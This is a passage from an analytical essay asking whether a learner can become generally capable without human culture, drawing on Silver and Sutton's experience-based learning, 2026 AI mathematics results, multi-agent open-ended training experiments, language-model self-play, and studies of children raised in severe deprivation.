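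AlphaGo Zero gives this argument only limited support. Yudkowsky ranks learners by how wide a range of environments they can master, and AlphaGo Zero ranks far below humans because it can learn only Go. It shows that a machine can surpass people very quickly within a narrow class of problems. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a much broader learner could be as quick. Civilisation is also an awkward model for a solitary learner, since it consisted of many people who taught and competed with one another.

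### Human data as a ceiling

By 2025 the most capable AI systems were language models trained mainly on human text. Silver and Sutton argue that this approach limits what AI can achieve. A model that imitates people can reproduce much of what people can do, but its training data doesn't include theorems that nobody has proved. They also think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the good text that could improve a strong model.

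Human judges can also limit what a model learns. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to get higher ratings. If the raters mistake a good plan for a bad one, the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn instead from "grounded" rewards, which depend on what actually happens. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good is giving a grounded reward, but an expert who only reads the recipe and judges it promising is not. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, and an AI scientist from measurements of a new material's strength.

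They imagine an AI trained on the thought of earlier periods. An AI trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world. An AI that only absorbed what people had written would have had no way to test its ideas like this, however well it reasoned.

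Silver and Sutton mainly want AI to depend less on records of what humans have already said and done, but they are not arguing for cutting it off from people. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience. An agent of the kind they describe could have a rich social environment and talk to its users for years. Their view is therefore compatible with a weaker form of the culture view, which holds that a learner needs to interact with others but doesn't need a stored record of human culture.

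One of their examples, a DeepMind program called AlphaProof that writes proofs in a formal language, began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated another hundred million by trial and error, using a separate program to check them, and became the first AI system to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total, but they came first, so the result does not show how far AlphaProof would have got without them.

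### The mathematics of 2026

Models that began with human text discovered a great deal in 2026 that people did not know, which suggests that human data is not a firm ceiling. In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about systems of polynomial equations that had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which were analysed in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's model had fully solved 63% of them and proved special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing.

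djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that in November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Within a few months, djbinder adds, AI systems had solved dozens of open problems, some alone and some with a human mathematician who relied heavily on them.

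These results refute the strong form of the ceiling claim. Silver and Sutton had written that the reinforcement learning then used on language models left them unable to "go beyond existing human knowledge". Models that started from human text have now gone well beyond that knowledge. The narrower claim that imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability may still be right, because developers also trained these models by reinforcement learning after pretraining, and outsiders cannot tell how much each stage contributed.

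Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. This suggests that persistence alone doesn't explain most of the results. A machine can disprove a general claim by trying cases until one fails, which takes less understanding than a proof that covers every case.

Another doubt is whether the models only rearranged what people already knew. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart, and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also remarks that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they apply repeatedly. If so, rearranging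 known ideas is a large part of how anyone makes discoveries, and it can lead well beyond what people already know.

Sauer's example also shows how much the models relied on human text. People had supplied the technique, the definitions and the problems. A learner with no text would have had to invent the idea of a manifold before it could solve a problem about one, and no result from 2026 shows that a machine could do this in a reasonable time. Mathematics also has one of Go's advantages, since a computer can check a formal proof without an experiment. The results are therefore weaker evidence about medicine or politics, where a model must wait to see what happens.

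### Starting without human data

Silver is now trying to build a general learner that does not start from human text. He left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded two months earlier. Fortune's January 2026 report on his departure describes him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that no other method could produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first funding round ever, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026). *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google Cloud supplies the company's computing power.

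The company wants to build what Silver calls a "superlearner", which would learn everything from basic movement to scientific discovery from its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Huang and Lin, who are investors and so likely to be optimistic, hope it could rediscover language, mathematics and science and then go further. The company does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026, so its plan is not yet evidence that the method works.

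Such a system would still depend on a good deal of human knowledge, even without human text. Huang and Lin write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If people build that world, they must decide how objects fall and collide, which problems the agent meets, and what earns a reward. An agent could learn a lot of physics in a good simulator, but only because programmers who knew physics had built the laws into it.

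Sutton has a more basic objection to relying on simulators. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call the use of synthetic data "a big mistake" and defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's model of the world is therefore always an approximation that the agent has to keep updating.

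If they are right, Solomonoff's bound is an even poorer guide to real learners than its computing requirements suggest. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the bound holds only if the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Solomonoff's method meets this condition because it considers every program. But an agent that is itself a small part of the world cannot hold a complete model of it, so it cannot expect to stop making mistakes. It may still learn well enough to be very capable, but that has to be tested by experiment.

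The big world hypothesis is a better argument for continued learning than against simulators. A simulator can be wrong in many details and still teach useful skills. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a robot hand that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation and that could then turn the faces of a real cube. The simulator did not reproduce friction and other physical details exactly, so the researchers varied them at random during training, and the network learned to cope with the variation. It is much less clear that this would work for persuading a customer or running a laboratory. A simulator for those skills would need something that behaves like other people, and nobody can write down laws of human behaviour as they can the laws of physics.

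## The view that open-ended play among agents can replace culture

Other learning agents are the obvious substitute for people. The open-ended play view holds that they could replace human company and culture if they, or a program that generates tasks, endlessly supplied new problems that were never too far beyond the learner's ability.

Supporters of this view agree with Chollet that an agent needs the company of others, and with Yudkowsky that it can do without human teachers. They have to show that play among agents can keep supplying problems, and that the skills agents learn this way are useful outside the world where they learned them.

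### What makes a process open-ended

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness mathematically. A system is open-ended for a given observer if it produces a series of "artifacts", such as inventions, organisms or game strategies, that are both novel and learnable to that observer. After seeing the artifacts up to time t, the observer predicts the one that will appear at a later time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures the prediction's error, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the system.

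Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. For every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that seeing more of the past always makes the future easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An endless mathematics textbook could meet both conditions. A student who has read three chapters can predict a little of chapter 5 and almost nothing of chapter 20, and some later chapter will be even harder to predict. But she will find chapter 20 much easier to predict once she has read the first 19.

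Hughes and colleagues describe two televisions that fail the test. One shows random noise. A viewer can learn the overall statistics of the noise, but after that no future picture is harder to predict than the next one, so the noise is not novel. The other television occasionally switches to a channel unrelated to the earlier ones. Each switch is a surprise, but watching the old channels does not help a viewer predict the new one, so the series is not learnable.

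Whether a process is open-ended depends on who is watching. If a system keeps designing new aircraft, a student of aerospace engineering may find the designs both novel and learnable. A mouse could learn nothing from them, and an alien who already knew all of aerospace engineering would find nothing new. A process can also stop being open-ended for the same observer. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty may find them novel and learnable until the reader begins to forget the early articles that the later ones rely on.

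An open-ended process does not necessarily produce general capability. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that could beat people who had studied its earlier ones, but it could only play Go. Language models are much more general, yet Hughes and colleagues argue that training on a fixed body of text cannot make them open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in the text would find nothing new in the model. Their argument covers only pretraining, and the models that proved new theorems in 2026 had also gone through reinforcement learning.

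Hughes and colleagues want to combine open-ended play with human data, and their reasons for starting from human data count against doing without it. There are vastly more possible problems than anyone could try, and most of them are pointless. In Go, the rules narrow the search, and people find AlphaGo's discoveries interesting largely because people invented the game. Outside a game, something else has to narrow the search. A model trained on human text can predict to some extent what people will find interesting. It can also vary an existing idea sensibly, whereas random changes would mostly produce nonsense.

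This argument is partly about usefulness, since Hughes and colleagues want discoveries that people can understand and benefit from. A system might become very capable while working on problems that no human cares about. But another part of the argument applies to any learner, because a search through all possible problems needs some way to tell promising ones from hopeless ones. A system without human data has to get that guidance from another source.

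### How competitors create tasks for one another

Competition is one possible source. Leibo and colleagues start from what they call the "problem problem", which is that researchers who want more general agents have to keep building new environments for them. This is about as laborious as designing video games. Living things get new environments without a designer, because each species changes the conditions for others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for example, released the oxygen that many later ones depend on.

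If a predator has learned to catch its prey in the open and the prey learns to hide, the predator's old method brings in less food, so it has a reason to try something else. Reinforcement learning usually requires an agent to trade off using what already works against exploring what might work better. When opponents keep changing, an agent that only pursues reward has to explore anyway. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

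Cooperation can create new tasks as well. Herders who share a pasture each gain by grazing more animals, even though together they may ruin it. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but this creates a new problem, because somebody has to do the punishing and each herder would prefer that the others do it.

None of this guarantees progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to answer rock with paper will soon meet scissors and have to go back to rock, and agents can repeat this cycle forever. The same thing can happen in a richer game if an agent forgets how to beat an old strategy. Programmers therefore usually save many earlier versions of an agent and make the current one play against them.

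Leibo and colleagues think that cultural memory does the same for people. Other animals compete too, but humans remember old solutions for much longer, so their innovations accumulate. If they are right, a learner needs a store of past solutions as well as the problems that competition creates. This is compatible with the open-ended play view, because a machine's store could be a folder of saved neural networks with nothing human in it.

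### Experiments from 2019 to 2023

Researchers tested these ideas in a series of experiments with agents that were tiny by 2026 standards. The experiments are still useful evidence because the agents learned without human text or recordings of human play.

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used a program to generate obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. POET begins with one flat course and one neural network with random weights. It then makes new courses by randomly altering old ones, for instance by widening a gap, raising a stump or roughening the ground. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks, and it favours courses unlike those it already has. Each course has its own network, which POET improves by testing 512 slightly altered copies and moving the network's weights towards those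 that did best. POET also regularly tries each network on the other courses.

A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on five of the courses that POET had solved. Success required 230 points, but the best of five attempts on each course scored only about 14 to 40. The networks had learned to stop in front of the obstacles because falling carried a 100-point penalty. Wang and colleagues also tried making a course harder step by step until it matched the target, with as much training as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest targets but not for the harder ones. A planned route to a difficult skill may therefore miss steps that a less directed search finds.

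These comparisons used courses that POET had made itself, so they give little evidence of how any one network would cope with a new course. POET's developers acknowledged in a follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), that the original demonstration had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, agents faced problems created by their opponents (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when they were all out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

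At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get over the walls. After only 10 million more, the hiders began locking the ramps far away before building their shelter. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because an agent could push itself even when off the ground. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

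This is the clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum. The researchers chose the objects and wrote one simple scoring rule, and competition produced six stages of strategy. But the skills did not carry over very well. Baker and colleagues trained agents on new tests, including navigation, construction and memory for hidden objects. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or finished better than agents starting from scratch on several tests, but the differences were "not drastic".

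DeepMind's XLand combined changing opponents with changing tasks. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated a huge number of three-dimensional worlds in which up to three players move among coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. A goal is a combination of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Each player sees what is in front of it and knows its own goal but not the others'. The training program checked candidate tasks and kept those the agent could learn from. Switching this selection off in one comparison reduced performance by about 65%.

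The final agent had trained on 700,000 different games. It earned some reward on every new task that a human could solve, but this is an easy standard because a single moment of success was enough. More impressively, it averaged at least 65% of the best possible score on a set of hand-written tasks. These included hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in training.

In another hand-written task, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a layout that could not occur in the training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with one of its gadgets and walked up. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether it was trying to make a ramp or just moving objects around because it was stuck. When it needed a ramp to cross a chasm, it fell in and could not get out. No training world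 had contained a pit without an exit.

The XLand agent tried to solve new tasks on the first attempt. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained a successor, AdA, to work them out over several attempts (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). In AdA's version of XLand, objects could react with one another. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might disappear and leave a purple cube. Some of these rules were hidden, so AdA had to experiment. Its weights stayed fixed during the tests, so it could improve only by remembering what had happened on earlier attempts.

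AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks selected from a pool of 25 billion. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved at least as steeply as human players over the first few attempts, although the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA did not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

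AdA is important evidence because the main disagreement about general capability concerns the ability to learn. AdA acquired the ability to learn new tasks within minutes, without human data. But it first needed 100 billion steps of practice, which is more than a century of play at the game's normal speed. All of that practice was on puzzles closely related to the test, whereas the human players had spent their lives mostly on other things.

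According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA also stopped showing many new abilities after about a month of training, because its tasks were not rich enough and its network was not large enough. The original experiments support this explanation. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for a larger network. These results give reason to expect further gains from bigger worlds and networks, but they don't establish how large those gains would be.

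### Opponents, demonstrators and traditions

The experiments differed in how social they were. Hide-and-seek had opponents and teammates, and the teammates helped. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with "intrinsic motivation", which rewards exploration and needs no opponent. They found that competition led to behaviour much closer to skills that matter to people than intrinsic motivation did.

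The main version of AdA, however, learned to experiment, remember and improve while training alone. A separate version learned to play with a partner. On new cooperative tasks, two copies of that version divided the work between them and did much better than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random. So training with other agents can teach cooperation, but an agent can learn to adapt without them if something else supplies suitable problems.

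AdA's tasks came from a generator that people had designed with great care. Hide-and-seek needed much less design, because each team's progress made the game harder for the other. Opponents may therefore be most valuable because they supply problems at the right level with little design work. This fits the argument of Leibo and colleagues, but it also means that a good enough task generator could provide the same benefit without social life.

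POET's robots never interacted, so they had no social environment in the usual sense, but they did inherit skills from one another. In one run, a robot on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied its network to a course with small stumps, where the robot kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the new network back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The original crouching network reached only 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off all transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

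These transfers resemble cultural learning, except that they don't depend on copying errors. In Henrich's model, improvement comes from lucky errors among many imperfect imitators, so perfect copying stops it. POET copies networks perfectly and still improves, because it trains each copy further and keeps it only if it passes a test on the new course.

XLand had something more like a tradition. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and could also play with the best agents from earlier generations. To check whether this helped, the researchers kept training the fourth generation while they trained the fifth. The fifth did better with the same amount of further training.

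The AdA team found a similar effect. A new network that first imitated a trained teacher outperformed the teacher, even when the comparison counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's. The student had no extra information about the world. The team suggests that imitation let it avoid bad habits that a network picks up early in training and then has trouble losing. If so, passing skills to a new learner does more than preserve knowledge, and machines can get this added benefit from other machines.

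Another DeepMind experiment studied learning from a demonstrator. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand and colleagues placed an agent in a simulated landscape where it had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. An expert program that knew the order sometimes showed the way and then disappeared. The agent learned through reinforcement learning alone to follow the expert, remember the route and continue without help. It could do this in new landscapes and could also follow a human player, although it had trained with no human data.

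This shows that an artificial agent can learn *how* to learn from others, which Herrmann and colleagues consider the distinctive human talent. But the programmers had given the expert the answer at the start, and the agent that learned it didn't pass it on. A tradition in Henrich's sense would need agents that found better routes themselves and passed them on over many generations. XLand comes closest, but it had only five generations.

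### Self-play with language models

From 2025, several groups applied self-play to language models. These models have already learned a great deal from human text, so the experiments test only whether a model that has absorbed human culture can keep improving without more human examples.

Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, has one model play two roles. As proposer, it invents small programming problems, such as a short program and an input for which the solver must predict the output. As solver, it tries to answer them. A computer runs the programs to check the answers. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is

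1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and 0 when s is 0 or 1.

The proposer therefore receives a reward of 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in eight, and nothing for one it always or never gets right. It learns to invent problems that are hard but possible, much as POET keeps courses of intermediate difficulty. The researchers applied the method to a seven-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family that was already specialised for programming. Its average score rose by about 5 percentage points on programming tests and about 15 on mathematics tests, even though the method trained it only on programming problems.

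In SPIRAL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead plays simple two-player games against a copy of itself that improves as it does. Practice at Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with three cards, raised a small Qwen model's results by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. The same model improved less when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games by expert players. Opponents that stayed the same throughout training were also less useful than one that improved.

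It is surprising that training on poker should help with mathematics, and part of the explanation may be what the models had already learned in pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model specialised in mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Models from some other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Reinforcement learning can evidently bring out methods that a model already has from pretraining, so a higher score after self-play does not prove that self-play taught the model anything new. SPIRAL's controls partly address this problem, because the other forms of training had the same chance to bring out existing methods.

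Self-play can also go wrong without an outside check. In Go the rules determine who has won, and in Absolute Zero the computer checks answers by running the program. R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025) again has one copy of a model set problems for another, but it takes the solver's most common answer as correct. The models improved at first. As the problems got harder, though, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Agents that can consult only one another may end up agreeing on mistakes.

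All three methods start from a pretrained model, because a network with random weights cannot write a program that runs or read the rules of poker. Agents that learn in generated worlds also start from pretrained models. SIMA 2, which DeepMind presented in November 2025, can improve by playing in unfamiliar virtual worlds, including ones that another AI model generates. But it is built around the language model Gemini, which suggests tasks and judges the results, and it first learned from recordings of human players.

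By 2026, much of the interest in groups of agents was in what they could do together. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive through societies of agents that can collectively do more than any one model. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination among agents as one of four paths from general to superhuman intelligence. These forecasts are compatible with the culture view, since a society of language models would begin with much of what humans have written down and add to it.

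### How general the agents became

AdA is probably the most general of the agents in these experiments that learned without human data. Its world allows more than 10^40 different tasks, but they are less varied than that number suggests, because they all involve moving simple objects around under the same physics with the same controls. A chess program could similarly face an astronomical number of positions and still only be able to play chess.

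In Chollet's terms, AdA and the XLand agent show fairly broad generalisation inside a small world. They handled new layouts, new goals and partly new rules. They were much less reliable when a task required something they had almost never met in training, such as pushing one object with another or escaping from a pit, even though people find these small steps. The results show no sign of the extreme generalisation that would take an agent from coloured blocks to medicine or law.

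Wang and colleagues, who built one of these systems, wrote that no amount of competition at a fixed task, such as Go, would produce an AI that can "write poetry, engage in philosophy, and invent math". They concluded that the environment, and eventually the reward, must change along with the agents. XLand changed both, but its goals still came from a fixed list of relations between objects, and no sequence of such goals would lead an agent to write poetry.

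Supporters can reply that nobody has yet trained agents in a rich enough world, or for long enough. Larger task pools and networks have brought improvements, so it is reasonable to hope that richer worlds and longer training would be enough, and Ineffable Intelligence is now attempting something close to this. The difficulty is finding a source for the richer world. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the internet as an environment, or models that learn from video to simulate the world. Both would reintroduce a large amount of human knowledge, even if the agent itself never studied a human example.

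Agents could instead enrich the world themselves by inventing their own signs, tools and institutions. Baker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which agents that had to cooperate developed ways to communicate. If such signals grew into a language in which agents could record what they had learned, later agents would have a symbolic environment largely independent of ours. In published experiments, no group of agents has come close to this without human data. Agents may need far more time and computation, or human culture may contain something that play does not readily reproduce.

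## What children deprived of care and company show

Human children are the only learners certain to become generally capable in the ordinary course of growing up. Studying children who had too little contact with other people is one way to find out what that contact provides. No researcher may isolate a child, so the evidence comes from children whom parents or governments had already neglected.

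### Isolated children

In 1800 a boy of about 12 came out of the woods in Aveyron, in southern France, unable to speak. A doctor, Jean Itard, named him Victor and spent about five years teaching him. Victor learned to follow instructions and to spell a few words with cut-out letters, but he never learned to talk. In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles found a 13-year-old girl, now known as Genie. Her father had kept her shut in a room since she was a toddler, tied her to a chair and beaten her when she made a noise. She later learned many words but never mastered English grammar.

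Chollet's claim about feral children rests on cases like these, and they prove little. Nobody knows what Victor was like before he lived in the woods. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel, who examined him, thought he had been intellectually disabled from birth. If Pinel was right, isolation did not cause the disability, and Victor's family may have abandoned him because of it. A doctor had also suspected that Genie was disabled before her father locked her away. Even if she was a healthy baby, she was later badly malnourished, beaten, and kept alone in silence, so her case cannot show which of these did the damage.

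*Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) describes a case with much better records of the children's condition before the deprivation. Identical twin boys were born in Czechoslovakia in 1960, and their mother died soon afterwards. They spent 11 months in a children's home, which recorded their development as normal. Their father then remarried, and the twins lived with a stepmother who hated them from before the age of two until they were seven. She kept them in a small unheated closet, often locked them in the cellar, and forbade the other four children to talk to them or play with them. Their only toys were a few building bricks.

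The boys had rickets and could barely walk when the authorities removed them in December 1967. They communicated with each other mostly by gestures and could repeat only two or three words at a time. Television and moving toys frightened them. Koluchova, a psychologist who examined them, put their mental age at about three when they were seven and a quarter. That is an IQ of about 41 by the old method of dividing mental age by actual age.

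She thought an IQ figure would be misleading, because the boys were already improving quickly and their failures seemed to come from experiences they had missed. For example, the twins did not understand that a picture stands for an object, so she could not use pictures to test their vocabulary, because they might have failed on words they knew. She showed them pictures the same size and colour as the real objects, and after repeated comparisons they understood the connection and extended it to other things.

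In the 15 months after June 1968, the twins' mental age rose by three years, more than twice the normal rate. In July 1969 they moved in with two unmarried sisters, one of whom became their foster mother. When the twins were eight years and four months old, their IQs were 80 and 72, on a scale where the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. By age 11, their IQs had risen to 95 and 93. They had also moved from a special school to an ordinary one, where they were in a class three years below their age. As adults, both had families of their own.

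To use the distinction from the village girl's case, the twins had lost years of skills and knowledge but had kept most of their ability to learn. Koluchova assumed that they bore their situation better than a single child could have because they had each other. This is plausible, but she had no child with the same history who had been isolated alone to compare them with. Their normal first year may also have helped.

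The twins fell far behind even though they had each other for constant company. At seven, they had the skills of three-year-olds. The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment got much further by playing with others who knew no more than they did, but those agents had a changing game to play. The twins, in an almost empty room, lacked interesting problems as well as teachers, and we cannot tell from their case which lack held them back.

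### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Institutions for abandoned children provide more cases to study. In older studies, children adopted later generally had lower IQs, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review of research on deprivation. But families may choose the healthier or more responsive children first, in which case the children left behind would score lower even if the institution did them no harm.

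The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning children to foster care or institutional care. It began in 2000 and 2001 at the invitation of Romania's secretary of state for child protection, when the country kept tens of thousands of children in institutions and Bucharest had almost no foster care. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, 2007) explains that the researchers screened 187 children in the city's six institutions for young abandoned children and excluded 51 for medical reasons, such as genetic syndromes and signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The remaining 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 to each group, and they recruited and paid 56 foster families themselves. They also tested 72 children of similar ages who lived with their own parents in Bucharest.

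Nelson's team reported the scores in early childhood, and Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, reported those at 18. The average scores were:

| Group | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to institutional care | 77.1 | 73.3 | 64.7 |
| Assigned to foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 | 73.5 |
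| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 | 94.8 |

The first column gives a developmental quotient, the infant-test equivalent of IQ. The researchers used a different test at each age, so scores should be compared between groups of the same age, and the columns do not show that any group declined. Foster care raised scores by about 8 or 9 points at each age, and the gain was still there at 18, almost 14 years after the researchers handed the foster programme over to the local authorities. Such a lasting gain is unusual, because gains from early programmes for disadvantaged children often fade.

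The benefit of a good family is probably larger than 9 points. The researchers did not stop Romanian officials from moving children, and by 54 months only 20 of the 68 children assigned to institutional care still lived in an institution. Many others had returned to their parents or moved into new government foster homes. The researchers still counted every child in their original group, because regrouping them would have brought back the bias that random assignment removes. The 9 points therefore measure the effect of being offered good foster care early, compared with a mixture of institutional care and later family care.

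The size of the effect is still uncertain, because only 95 of the 136 children contributed to the results at age 18. When Humphreys and colleagues adjusted for the children's scores before random assignment, which they had for slightly fewer children, the estimate fell from 9.0 points to 7.3.

Foster care closed only a fifth to a third of the gap with children who had always lived at home. Institutional life may not explain all of the remaining gap, because nobody chose at random which children grew up at home. The institutionalised children weighed about 570 grams less at birth, on average, and their mothers may have had worse food and medical care during pregnancy.

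*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a later follow-up that measured practical abilities such as self-care, communication and getting on with people. At nearly 19, the foster care group performed like typical 15.2-year-olds and the institutional care group like typical 12.5-year-olds, both well behind the family group. The latest follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), measured physical health at 22. The foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the institutional care group, so moving to a family did not improve every outcome.

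### The English and Romanian adoptees

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages. The children had typically entered in the first few months of life and stayed for 1 to 43 months, with an average of 12.5. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*, a paper from the study, describes poor food and hygiene in the orphanages and little or no personal care or stimulation.

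The researchers did not assign children at random, but political events made the length of their stay in the orphanages partly random. Almost no child left until the Ceaușescu regime fell in 1989, according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, a review of such studies. How long a child stayed therefore depended mainly on when the child was born, and much less on how healthy or clever the child was. For comparison, the researchers followed 52 children adopted within the UK before the age of six months.

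The Romanian children were extremely small and far behind in their development when they arrived, but many had caught up substantially by the age of six. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, followed them into young adulthood. Those who had spent less than six months in an orphanage had about as few problems as the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had more trouble with attention and overactivity, more symptoms resembling autism, and more difficulty keeping an appropriate distance from strangers, and these problems persisted into adulthood. They also had a higher rate of cognitive impairment at first, but not in adulthood.

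Emotional problems appeared later. Maughan, in *Long-term sequelae of early deprivation*, suggests that they could result from the earlier difficulties or from a hidden vulnerability to later stress.

The cognitive recovery was probably incomplete. A later analysis of the same adoptees found lasting neuropsychological deficits in adulthood, according to PsyPost's *Even short periods of childhood deprivation can cause lasting neurological changes*. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment*, a review of nutrition and development, adds that differences in the adoptees' brain structure partly explained their lower IQs. These findings are consistent with a normal rate of impairment, because a group's average score can be somewhat lower without more of its members scoring low enough to count as impaired.

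The adoptees nevertheless seem to have recovered much better than the Bucharest children, whose average IQ at 18 was very low even in the foster care group. Maughan asks whether adoptive homes were a more effective remedy. These homes were relatively well-off and usually permanent. Humphreys and colleagues could compare the placements of 48 Bucharest foster children, and 28 of them had left their original foster family by 18. Those who stayed had the largest gains. This may be because stability helps, or because families found it harder to keep children with more difficulties.

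The adoptees had also left the orphanages younger on average, and the two studies used different tests and comparison groups. The data do not show how much each difference mattered. The adoptees' results do show that a year or so of extreme deprivation at the start of life does not always leave a person with a serious intellectual disability.

### Sensitive periods

A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which an experience has a larger and more lasting effect than it would earlier or later. Researchers often call it a critical period if the limit is strict and nothing afterwards can make up for what was missed. Song learning in some birds comes close to this.

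In Bucharest, children who moved to a family earlier did better. At 42 months, those placed before 18 months old scored 94 on average, those placed between 18 and 24 months scored 89, and those placed later scored about 80. Nelson's team at first saw signs of a sensitive period that ended at around age two, but after a closer look they preferred the simpler conclusion that earlier is better. Each additional month in the institution was associated with a score 0.85 points lower at 42 months. Humphreys and colleagues found a similar difference of 0.81 points per month at age 18, but the relationship was weak, and age at placement explained only about 6% of the differences in IQ.

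A steady loss of this kind can occur without a sensitive period. Among children who enter an institution at birth, those who leave at 30 months are older on leaving than those who leave at 12 months, but they have also had bad care for longer. To allow for the time spent in a good home, Nelson's team compared children placed at about 12 months with children placed at about 27 months, after both groups had been in foster care for 16 to 18 months. The earlier group scored 89.6 and the later one 83.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later group had also lived in an institution for longer, so even a clear difference would not have shown that age itself mattered. To test the effect of age, researchers would need to compare children who spent equally long in the same conditions at different ages.

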